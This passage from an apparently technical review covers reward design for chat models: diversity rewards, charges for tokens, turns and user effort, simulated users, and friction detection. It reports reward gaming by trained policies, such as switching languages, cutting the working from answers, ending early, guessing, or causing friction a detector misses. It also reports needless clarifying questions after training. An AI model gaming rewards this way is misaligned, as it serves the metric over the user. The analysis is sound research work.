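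None of these formulas accounts for the structure of a story. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses a language model to reduce each story to a graph of characters, places and events, with the names removed. It then estimates how many changes would turn one graph into another, relative to the size of the larger graph. This measure agreed with judgements of structural diversity better than embedding-based measures did, but it depends on the language model converting the stories to graphs correctly.

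### How varied current models are

Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers from each of 20 models on 1,100 prompts that invite varied answers. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers per prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than most of the models' did.

The NoveltyBench test has a utility score that combines diversity with quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability 0.8, and that a repeat is worth nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36 out of 10, slightly more than the 2.24 a model would score by giving one perfect answer ten times.

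Later models still repeat themselves. When Albalak and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of the 100 hand-written NoveltyBench prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers fell into only 2.8 distinct classes on average. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), 16 open-weight models wrote over 1.1 million poems, and every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

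It is less certain how much of this repetition is specific to models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that "time" was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and that *Artificial Hivemind* collected no human answers to compare with the models'. In a rough comparison by Matthews and Hamilton, the most frequent 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of word occurrences in the models' poems, against 25% in a collection of human poems. But the human collection held only 1,442 poems, all by published poets, on a different mix of subjects and forms.

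The models can also produce more variety than they usually do. Each one rhymed at least 3,794 different words somewhere in its poems. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the distance between answers, and Zhang and colleagues got more distinct answers by asking for a different one while earlier answers were still in context. But in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an average diversity of only 0.49 when told to be diverse, and across models, quality tended to be better with the plain prompt. Still, a developer can try a prompt in an afternoon, so it makes sense to do that before changing the reward.

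### Multiplying quality by diversity

DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, puts the learned partition into the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, score each rollout by multiplying its quality by the share of the other rollouts that differ from it in meaning:

$$r_i=q_i\times\frac{\text{number of other rollouts that differ from }y_i}{n-1}$$

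Here q<sub>i</sub> is a reward model's score and n is the number of rollouts. An answer should need both high quality and a different meaning to earn a high reward, but the product doesn't guarantee that. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first three mean the same thing.

| Answer | Quality | Share of others that differ | Product | Product if quality must reach 0.5 |
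|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

D, the worst answer, gets the highest reward. After subtracting the group mean of 0.25, D has an advantage of 0.05 and A has 0.017, so training reinforces D three times as strongly as A. It also makes B, a decent answer, less likely. Larger groups make this worse. If seven of eight rollouts have the same meaning and the best of them has a quality of 0.8, the eighth gets the highest reward with any quality above 0.8/7, or 0.11.

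A quality threshold of 0.5 reduces D's reward to zero, so A wins. The diversity term then has no effect on the order of A, B and C, which is reasonable because they mean the same thing. If D had a quality of 0.6, it would pass the threshold and win with a reward of 0.60, which is the intended effect of the diversity term. The threshold only helps if D's quality score is accurate, so if the reward model overrates fluent nonsense, the nonsense will pass.

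The product also depends on the zero point of the quality scale, which is arbitrary in a Bradley–Terry reward model. Subtracting 0.2 from every quality score in the example changes the products to 0.20, 0.17, 0.13 and 0.10, so A wins without a threshold.

In the chat experiments, Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, sampling eight rollouts per prompt. They used GPT-4o as the judge for win rates and NoveltyBench to count the distinct answers out of ten.

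| Model and training | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Quality reward only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality reward only, no division by spread | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
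| Quality reward only | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

Training the smaller model on quality alone cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, and DARLING prevented the loss. The gain in quality is less clear, because DARLING subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the spread, whereas the main baseline does both. When the baseline also skipped the division, it came within three points of DARLING on AlpacaEval and within one on creative writing. The division also affected diversity, since the partition reward yielded only 3.35 distinct answers when rewards were divided by the spread.

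The diversity result is also uncertain, because the classifier in the reward learned from the same human labels as the classifier in NoveltyBench, and the policy may have learned to exploit mistakes that both make. One sample prompt asks for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet and says no long explanation is needed. The original 70B model said "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with several lines of reasons anyway.

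Li and colleagues tried replacing the partition with the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other rollout. The smaller model did about as well with the judges (53.8% on AlpacaEval) but gave only 3.59 distinct answers. Much of the variety it was rewarded for was in the wording.

In mathematics, the word-sequence reward failed more visibly. The policy often earned it by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. With a four-billion-weight Qwen model, accuracy was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% from ordinary training. DARLING reached 26.9% with a classifier trained for mathematics, and the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%.

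### Weighting preference pairs by creativity

A diversity signal doesn't have to score rollouts. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, multiply the loss for each pair by a creativity score for the preferred answer:

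$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[(\lambda_d\delta+\lambda_n\nu+\lambda_s\xi+\lambda_q\gamma)\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The preferred answer is y<sup>w</sup>, the rejected one is y<sup>l</sup>, and each λ sets the weight of one signal. Diversity δ is the preferred answer's mean embedding distance from the other preferred answers to the prompt. Novelty ν compares the spread in meaning among the answer's words with the same measure for the whole set. Surprise ξ is the answer's improbability under a second language model, and γ is a reward model's quality score. Ismayilzada and colleagues rescale each signal to run from 0 to 1, so a pair with a total weight of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1.

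The novelty formula takes an absolute difference, so an answer whose words are unusually close in meaning also scores as novel. The printed surprise formula uses the probability of the whole answer without dividing by its length, which would make longer answers score as more surprising. But the program scores human answers collected in advance, so the policy can't raise any of these scores by writing something strange. This also means that the policy learns only from ideas people have already had.

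The human answers come from MuCE, a dataset of more than 200,000 responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity. At least two people rated each response. Ismayilzada and colleagues selected about 42,000 English preference pairs and trained Llama and Mistral models with seven to eight billion weights. They report that these models' answers were more novel, diverse and surprising than GPT-4o's in automated and human evaluations, and that quality stayed high.

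Sahu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, tested how well a Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way writes stories. Its stories had more structural diversity than the ordinary chat model's (0.514 compared with 0.366) and scored slightly higher on a reward model for writing quality (6.09 compared with 5.93 on a ten-point scale). But ignoring part of the prompt is an easy way to make a story different, and the stories' relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.09 out of 5. The rival method had higher diversity and also lost relevance, falling to 3.39.

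### Bonuses that only correct answers can earn

In mathematics, a program can check the answer before paying for novelty. ExTra, the method of Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, keeps a memory Φ(x) of answers to each prompt, including the other rollouts in the current group and up to six recent correct answers. A new answer with vector z earns

$$b(y)=\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is correct}]\cdot\Big(1-\max_{z'\in\Phi(x)}\cos(z,z')\Big)$$

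The formula uses the closest match rather than the average, so a near copy of one stored solution gets almost no reward, even if it is far from the others. A wrong solution gets no reward, however unusual it is.

Hu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. Compared with ordinary training, this bonus alone raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 4.0 points and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 4.2 points. The full method, which also restarts difficult problems from promising partial solutions, raised accuracy from 47.1% to 52.0% and the 16-attempt share from 66.4% to 73.2%. On a second small model, the gains were 1.0 and 2.6 points.

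With the restarts in place, a bonus weight of 1 gave the best results, while a weight of 5 cut accuracy to 41.6%, below the 48.0% that the model reached with no bonus. An excessive bonus harmed training even though the correctness check stopped wrong answers from earning it. When Hu and colleagues replaced embeddings with counts of four-word sequences, the 16-attempt figure fell from 73.2% to 68.2%, and it fell to 67.9% when they used surprise under the current policy instead.

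Maniparambil and colleagues instead measured surprise under a frozen model, which keeps the measure from shifting as the policy trains. For each correct rollout, they averaged the 100 largest token losses and standardised the result against the other correct rollouts for the same prompt. They limited this score to between −2 and 2 and added a tenth of it to the reward, so the least surprising correct rollouts lost up to 0.2 points.

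A seven-billion-parameter model was trained on logic puzzles and tested on 100 hard competition mathematics problems. With the bonus, it solved 36% of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29% without the bonus. Accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 2.8% to 3.2%. Ordinary training had made the model much less likely to propose a tentative idea or abandon a failed one, and the bonus partly reversed both changes. On the training puzzles, measured at the step where each run did best on them, the bonus lowered accuracy on one type from 79.5% to 50.0% and raised it on another from 65% to 80%.

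These results are a weak guide to chat. Someone using a model to solve a mathematics problem can sample 32 attempts and keep the one that passes a correctness check, so variety helps even if most attempts fail. A chat user usually reads only one answer. In chat, a threshold on a reward model's score would also usually have to replace the correctness check, and it is much less reliable because the policy can learn to exceed it with a bad answer.

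### The case against rewarding varied answers directly

Albalak and colleagues object to rewarding creative answers at all. Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded answer more likely, but an answer the policy repeats is no longer new. They call this the creative paradox and argue that training should instead reinforce the process that leads to creative answers.

One method trains a model to write a short hint, called a primer, which a second, frozen model reads along with the user's prompt. The primer earns a reward if the resulting answers are good, far from the frozen model's usual answers, and different from one another. Another judge checks that the primer is specific and faithful to the prompt. Without a primer, the frozen model answered a question about the first thing a time traveller notices by describing a shimmering sky. With a primer to choose an object that shouldn't exist in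 that era, it described an obsidian tablet threaded with an impossible metal.

To test models on NoveltyBench, Albalak and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from Qwen3-8B models. They discarded answers below a threshold for quality or deviation and counted the distinct classes among the rest, which avoids the fault in the four-answer example. In the table, "embedding reward" is quality multiplied by mean embedding distance within the group.

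| Method | Quality (out of 100), with deviation reward | Distinct classes before filtering, with deviation reward | After filtering, with deviation reward | After filtering, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding reward | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| Creative Priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 | 16.1 |

The filtering changes the ranking of the baselines. The embedding reward produced more distinct classes than DARLING, but the filtering removed most of them. The policy trained on it had drifted towards terse fragments, and answered the time-traveller prompt with a single line about neon and mirrored walkways. Increasing the group size from 8 to 64 raised deviation further but lowered quality from 77.3 to 69.1 and the number of distinct classes from 33.4 to 24.5.

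The results support priming as a method more strongly than they support the paradox. DARLING with a deviation reward matched priming without one, so choosing the right comparison set accounts for much of the difference. A diversity reward within the group also shrinks as an answer becomes common, which partly counters the repetition that Albalak and colleagues expect. Priming also gives the frozen model 64 different prompts, while the baselines get the same prompt 64 times. Even an untrained primer raised the mean embedding distance between answers from 0.12 to 0.21 with no loss of quality. Training increased diversity much further, and the trained primer also worked with models it was not trained with, raising the number of distinct classes from 2.8 to 28.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Priming requires an extra generation for every answer.

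### Prompts that need the same answer every time

Most requests to a chat model don't call for variety. Zhang and colleagues found that the vast majority of the WildChat prompts they examined didn't allow several valid answers. For example, "What is the capital of Kenya?" has only one, unlike "List a capital city in Africa". Suppose seven of eight rollouts answer Nairobi, with a quality of 0.9, and one answers Mombasa, with a quality of 0.2. Under the product reward, each correct answer receives 0.13 and the wrong one receives 0.20. A quality threshold of 0.5 would fix this case, but reward models often overrate confident errors. If Mombasa were given a quality of 0.6, it would pass the threshold and receive more than four times the reward of each Nairobi answer.

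The safer remedy is to leave diversity out of the reward for such prompts. Albalak and colleagues had a language model rate each training prompt for open-endedness, complexity and creative potential, and kept about 21,000 that scored at least 6 out of 9. Li and colleagues used a random sample of WildChat instead. On Arena-Hard's difficult general prompts, their smaller DARLING model won 31.1% of comparisons, against 33.9% for ordinary training, a difference within the margin of error. These win rates don't measure whether the model gives the same correct answer each time. A developer who adds a diversity term should therefore also ask a set of factual questions repeatedly and count how often the answers change.

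## Charging for tokens, turns and the user's effort

A good answer can take more time, money or effort than it is worth to the person who asked for it. Developers account for this by reducing the reward according to the tokens, turns or user effort an interaction takes. The length penalties in the earlier experiments corrected a bias in the reward model. The deductions here represent resources that somebody actually spends, so a developer must first determine who spends them.

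The provider pays for computation, which grows with every token the model generates, whether or not the user sees it. The user spends time and effort typing, reading, waiting and taking another turn. Computation and user effort often move in opposite directions. A clarifying question may take only 20 tokens to generate, but the user has to think and reply. Hidden reasoning before an answer can use thousands of tokens, but the user only has to wait.

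### The shape of the charge

Suppose the task score s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the charge for each of an answer's n tokens is λ = 0.0005. The table shows the reward for four answers under four kinds of charge. The target length is 400 tokens, and the charge in the last row is capped at 0.5.

| Charge | Correct, 400 tokens | Correct, 3,000 tokens | Wrong, 50 tokens | Wrong, 400 tokens |
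|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: s − λn | 0.80 | −0.50 | −0.025 | −0.20 |
| Capped: s − min(λn, 1) | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.025 | −0.20 |
| Target length: s − λ\|n − 400\| | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.175 | 0.00 |
| Only on success: s(1 − min(λn, 0.5)) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The linear charge has no upper limit, so a quick wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one. With the cap, the correct answer scores slightly higher, but tokens after the 2,000th add nothing to the charge. A target discourages answers that are too short as well as too long, but someone has to know the right length for each prompt. Charging only successful answers keeps every correct answer above every wrong one and removes the reward for failing quickly. Failing conversations can then run on without a charge, so this method needs a turn limit. It also needs a clear test of success, which most chat lacks.

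### Scoring an answer by the conversation that follows

A reward that looks at one response at a time gives a clarifying question very little, because the benefit arrives a turn or two later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each response by simulating what comes next. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a known goal, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. The program does this three times for each response m and averages the results:

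$$\mathrm{MR}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{judge}}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)\big]$$

R<sub>task</sub> compares the solution at the end of the simulated conversation with a reference. R<sub>judge</sub> is a language model's grade, from 0 to 1, for how interactive the assistant was. The last term is a penalty for the tokens the user reads and writes.

In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumes that the user wants everything in lower case with common words removed, while the trained model asks which options the user wants. The first response gets a higher score on an ordinary helpfulness grade because it looks more complete. The second scores much higher when the simulated future conversation is graded, where it leads to code that passes every test.

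Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it with simulated users. The table shows results for the version trained by direct preference optimisation on freshly sampled conversations. Token counts are the tokens the model generated per conversation.

| Model | Document similarity to reference (BLEU) | Tokens | Code tests passed | Tokens | Maths accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
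| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 2,490 | 9.3% | 1,590 | 11.0% | 3,400 |
| Same model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 2,180 | 11.0% | 1,510 | 12.5% | 2,900 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 2,000 | 13.0% | 1,310 | 16.5% | 2,370 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative to the better baseline, and the absolute gains are small. Its 46.3% gain in interactivity is even weaker evidence, because the reward included a grade for interactivity.

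The cap also matters because a conversation that has passed it can grow longer without further penalty. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics. At the higher rate, the penalty reaches its cap at 2,000 tokens, and the trained model's mathematics conversations averaged more than that.

The best evidence for the method comes from a study in which 201 people wrote documents with one of the three assistants. Those using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original model. They also spent 10.4% less time than those using the original model and 15.6% less time than those using the prompted one. Everyone had to take at least eight turns, so the study was a poor test of whether training leads to fewer turns. One participant complained that the prompted model asked "the same questions over and over", and another complained that CollabLLM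 asked for information they had already given.

Training also made the model ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90% before training, while it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

### Putting a price on effort

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, count the user's typing and turns separately from the assistant's text. Their model can ask a question, show a draft, or submit the last draft it showed. Before showing a draft, it predicts the user's reply, and if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, it revises the draft, up to three times. The user sees only the last version. The interaction cost is

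$$C=\alpha\,\frac{n}{N}+\gamma\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\ell_u}{B_u}\Big)+\beta\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\ell_a}{B_a}\Big),\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

and the reward is the task score minus 0.01C. Here n is the number of user turns and N the maximum, ℓ<sub>u</sub> and ℓ<sub>a</sub> are the tokens in the user's and the assistant's visible messages, and B<sub>u</sub> and B<sub>a</sub> are token budgets.

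Suppose the weights are 0.5 for turns, 0.3 for user tokens and 0.2 for assistant tokens. If a conversation uses 4 of 10 turns, 150 of 300 user tokens and 800 of 1,000 assistant tokens, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.51. Multiplying this by the overall weight of 0.01 takes 0.0051 off the reward.

One more turn adds 0.05 to the penalty. If the question takes 30 tokens and the user's reply 20, the tokens add another 0.026. The total is 0.076, or 0.00076 after weighting, so the question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.076 percentage points.

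With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the penalty for the same question is 0.038. If the question raises the chance of success from 60% to 63%, the reward falls by 0.008 and training discourages asking it. A policy that guesses straight away might use one turn, 30 user tokens and 300 assistant tokens, for a weighted penalty of 0.07. The penalty for the four-turn conversation is 0.255, so it has to succeed 18.5 percentage points more often to earn the same reward.

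A small weight on interaction cost can still have a large effect, because Zeng and colleagues normalise rewards within a group of four conversations per task, dividing by the spread. When task scores tie within a group, interaction cost alone determines what training reinforces. For example, if all four conversations succeed, with costs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their rewards run from 0.997 down to 0.994. Dividing by this small spread gives advantages of 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, and a weight of 0.5 would give the same four numbers. If all four fail, the failure with the lowest interaction cost gets the largest boost. The size of the weight matters when task scores differ within the group.

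Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a larger Qwen model simulating the user. They also trained Qwen3-8B to predict the simulated user's replies, and the table also includes results without this prediction training or without the penalty. The writing score measures word overlap with a reference document.

| Training | Maths solved | Visible tokens, maths | Code tests passed | Turns, code | Writing score | Turns, writing |
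|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 1,104 | 34.0% | 1.65 | 13.7 | 1.00 |
| Same reward, no drafting loop | 74.1% | 2,255 | 48.9% | 2.01 | 17.9 | 1.00 |
| Full method | 79.6% | 541 | 51.1% | 3.57 | 19.1 | 4.89 |
| No charge for effort | 82.2% | 871 | 54.4% | 3.98 | 19.2 | 6.00 |
| No prediction training | 77.8% | 290 | 47.0% | 3.78 | 18.0 | 5.69 |
| Neither | 77.2% | 581 | 48.1% | 4.29 | 18.1 | 5.79 |

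Removing the charge from the full method raised all three scores, by 2.5 points in mathematics and 3.4 in code. The standard errors are about 1.6 and 3.1 points, so the charge may have lowered quality slightly or not at all. It clearly saved the user effort in writing tasks, reducing their replies from 5.0 to 3.9 per conversation. Without the charge, every writing conversation ran to the six-turn limit.

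The trained model almost never asked questions in mathematics, where the problem is fully stated, but asked often in writing. To check whether it had stopped exploring, Zeng and colleagues added a bonus for varying its actions. In mathematics, questions rose from 0% to 22% of its actions, and the share of problems solved fell from 79.6% to 72.6%. Scores in code and writing also fell, but by less. It therefore seems better to reward a model for what its questions achieve than for asking them.

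### Rewarding the information a question recovers

Both designs so far start from tasks with a reference solution. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, work with everyday requests to a commercial assistant. They took 4,930 complete requests, listed the goals and details in each, and removed some to produce vague versions. A request for a Japanese restaurant suitable for a business dinner, with an area, a budget and a private room, becomes "Palo Alto Japanese food". A simulated user reveals a missing detail only when the model asks about it. The reward for a whole conversation of L questions is

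$$R=F_1-\lambda L$$

where F<sub>1</sub> is answer coverage. It combines the share of the user's requirements that the answer covers with the share of the answer's assumptions that the user really had.

The charge λ determines when the model should stop asking questions. Suppose a request has six requirements, the opening message states one, each question recovers one more, and the answer covers exactly the requirements stated or recovered so far. Coverage then rises with each question from 0.29 to 0.50, 0.67, 0.80, 0.91 and 1.00. At λ = 0.10, the model should stop after four questions, because the fourth adds 0.11 and the fifth only 0.09. At λ = 0.15, it should stop after two. If it answers at once and invents five wrong details, coverage is 0.17, lower than the 0.29 it would get by covering only the stated requirement. The paper's table of training settings gives no value for λ, so a developer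 copying the method has to find one.

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't identify which question helped. The training method, DialogGRPO, therefore builds a map of possible conversations in advance. At each point, a stronger model that can see the missing details proposes several questions, and each question e earns

$$R_{\text{turn}}(e)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\tau_k)+\alpha\min(|\Delta_e|,\delta_{\max})$$

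The first term averages the reward over K continuations τ<sub>k</sub> from the map. The second term is a bonus for the number of details |Δ<sub>e</sub>| that the question recovered, up to a limit. Training compares the questions available at the same point and does not run a simulated user during the updates.

Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the vague requests. Qwen3.5-27B did so for 2.0% of the vaguest requests before training and 91.2% afterwards, and its answer coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.67. It asked questions about only 5.2% of complete requests, compared with 42.8% when a prompt encouraged questions. CollabLLM's released model asked about less than 5% of the vague requests, so what it learned from documents, code and mathematics hardly carried over.

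Better questions explain only part of the gain in coverage. Coverage also rose on complete requests, where no requirements were missing, from 0.58 to 0.74, so training had evidently changed how the model wrote its answers too. Coverage measures only whether an answer addresses the requirements, so a recommendation for a restaurant that closed last year could score perfectly.

### Savings that don't help the user

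Ending early is the easiest way for a model to look efficient. In the writing task of Zeng and colleagues, the model trained without the drafting loop took exactly one turn and generated 353 visible tokens, against 960 for the full method. It would win if only tokens and turns counted, but it never used the user's feedback. The charge for tokens and turns probably didn't cause the early stopping, since the untrained model also stopped after one turn, but it didn't correct it either. In the coding task, when the same model's first program failed a test, the model left the program unchanged, and these programs scored 30.0 on average. The full method continued after its own failed first programs and reached 46.2.

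An answer can also be too short to use. In the mathematics task, a correct final result earns full marks with or without an explanation, so deleting the working saves tokens without lowering the score. The version without prediction training got down to 290 visible tokens and still solved 77.8% of the problems, but nobody measured whether a student could follow its solutions. A developer who penalises length needs a task score that falls when an answer leaves out something useful.

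The same incentive encourages guessing. If the task score gives a plausible guess most of the marks, even a small penalty for asking a question makes guessing score higher. The coverage score counteracts this by penalising unsupported assumptions. An ordinary preference grade may not, because a confident answer with invented details often looks more helpful than a question.

Some reductions in turns only shift the user's work into fewer, longer messages. Zeng and colleagues gave turns a weight of 0.5 and user tokens a weight of 0.1, with limits of six turns and 2,000 user tokens for code and writing. Saving one turn therefore counts as much as saving 1,667 tokens of the user's typing. A policy could score higher by demanding a full specification in one message, even if three short replies would be easier to write. A per-turn penalty in the elicitation reward has the same weakness, since a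 question with five parts counts as one turn and can recover five details. Counting turns also doesn't distinguish wasted time from a delay that helps the user.

Work can also shift to the provider. The reward in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* doesn't penalise hidden drafts. With three revisions and a prediction for every draft, one visible turn in mathematics can require up to 9,728 generated tokens, most of which the formula ignores. The user may benefit, apart from the wait, but a provider that wants to limit its costs needs to add a separate penalty for these tokens to the reward.

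### Simulated users don't get tired

All three designs learn from simulated users, which answer the eighth question as readily as the first. CollabLLM's simulated user is instructed to make vague requests and occasional mistakes. It can leave when its goal is met or when it decides that the assistant can't help, but its instructions don't mention losing patience. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their results are probably an upper bound because their simulated user is cooperative.

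Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do 165 customer-service tasks in which language models usually play the customer, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and tended to change course quietly when the assistant made a mistake, whereas people objected. The simulators also rated the assistant too generously, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also reports that simulators are too cooperative, and attributes this to the training that turns language models into good assistants.

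The choice of simulated user affects what a policy learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. Then 283 people compared the results. The copy trained with a role-playing language model beat the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of the time. A larger role-playing model didn't help, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did, at least on an automated test.

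Fine-tuning a simulator on real messages doesn't fully solve the problem. In the customer-service comparison, UserLM-8B, the fine-tuned simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue*, scored 62.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, below several prompted models and the best score of 76.0. Real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. CollabLLM, which was trained with a role-playing simulator, still saved people time. It is safest to test a simulator on the task at hand by having real users judge the assistant it produces.

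Of the behaviours that simulated users lack, quitting matters most when setting a penalty for questions. Suppose a question raises the chance of success from 60% to 70% among users who answer it. If one user in seven quits when asked, overall success falls back to 60%. A simulation in which users never quit misses this loss, and no weight on turns can correct for it without data on when real users quit. A developer with conversation logs can estimate the quitting rate for each successive question and make the simulator quit equally often. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes a related approach, training simulators both to write the user's next message and to rate each of the assistant's turns from the user's point of view.

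## Detecting friction in a conversation

Friction is an event in a conversation that slows the user's progress, whether or not the delay is useful. Examples include a misread request, a wrong answer, and a question the user must answer before work can continue.

Counting turns can't identify friction. Ten turns might be a novelist working through ten scenes, or one request followed by nine attempts to repair the answer. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with Claude about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences. A penalty for each turn would therefore fall most heavily on high-stakes tasks.

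### Signs of friction and what else they can mean

| Sign | How a program detects it | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request | A language model labels the message, or two consecutive user messages have very similar embeddings | The user liked the first slogan and wants one in another tone |
| Correction | A language model looks for a statement that the answer was wrong or incomplete | The user has added a new requirement |
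| Clarification loop | Several rounds of questions pass without any progress on the task | A tax question really does depend on five facts |
| Regenerated answer | The interface logs the button press | The user wants a second poem to compare with the first |
| Long gap | Timestamps show a pause much longer than the user's usual one | The user is running the code |
| Abandonment | No message arrives within a set time, or the user changes the subject | The user got the answer and left |

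Product logs are enough to detect regenerated answers, gaps and departures. The other signs depend on what the user wrote, and language models have not been very good at recognising them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled user messages in 109 public conversations as praise, a rephrased request, a correction with or without the fix, a request for missing information, or no feedback. Two annotators agreed on whether a message contained any feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse. It found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, so flagging all of them would also have been right most of the time. A reward that used this detector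 would leave most friction unpenalised, and the policy could learn to cause the kinds that the detector misses.

Even a correctly detected complaint may not mean that the answer was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They had a language model decide whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it decided that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these decisions. Much of the remaining feedback is useful for personalisation but is a poor reason to make the original answer less likely for everyone.

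Corrections are still worth detecting because they can reveal faults that an LLM judge misses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong LLM judge preferred it in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. These figures are rough, because the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with people on real conversations (kappa of 0.24). On answers with planted errors, where kappa was 0.81, the judge chose the fixed answer in 54.6% of the larger model's cases and 80.9% of the smaller one's.

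Training on the feedback is harder than detecting it. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers to address users' complaints and then fine-tuned on the rewrites. This helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

### Friction in 250,000 conversations

Shao and colleagues studied 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, sampled from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, they never saw the conversations. They wrote questions for a language model to answer about each conversation, using Anthropic's analysis tool Clio, and received totals for groups of similar conversations.

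The model labelled each conversation in two stages. It first decided whether the conversation contained any friction, breakdown, difficulty or misalignment, such as misunderstandings, incorrect outputs or failed attempts. If so, it described what went wrong and how the user responded, named the root cause, and judged whether the friction was productive, unproductive or mixed. Productive friction leads to clarification, learning or a better result, while unproductive friction leads to confusion, wasted effort or no progress.

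Friction appeared in 49.7% of conversations. The model attributed it as follows:

| Source | Share of conversations with friction | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| User | 19.4% | Vague requests (18.8%), adversarial intent (0.6%) |
| Model | 38.6% | Limits on what the model could do (28.5%), invented facts (8.3%) |
| Both | 42.0% | A vague request that the model then misread |

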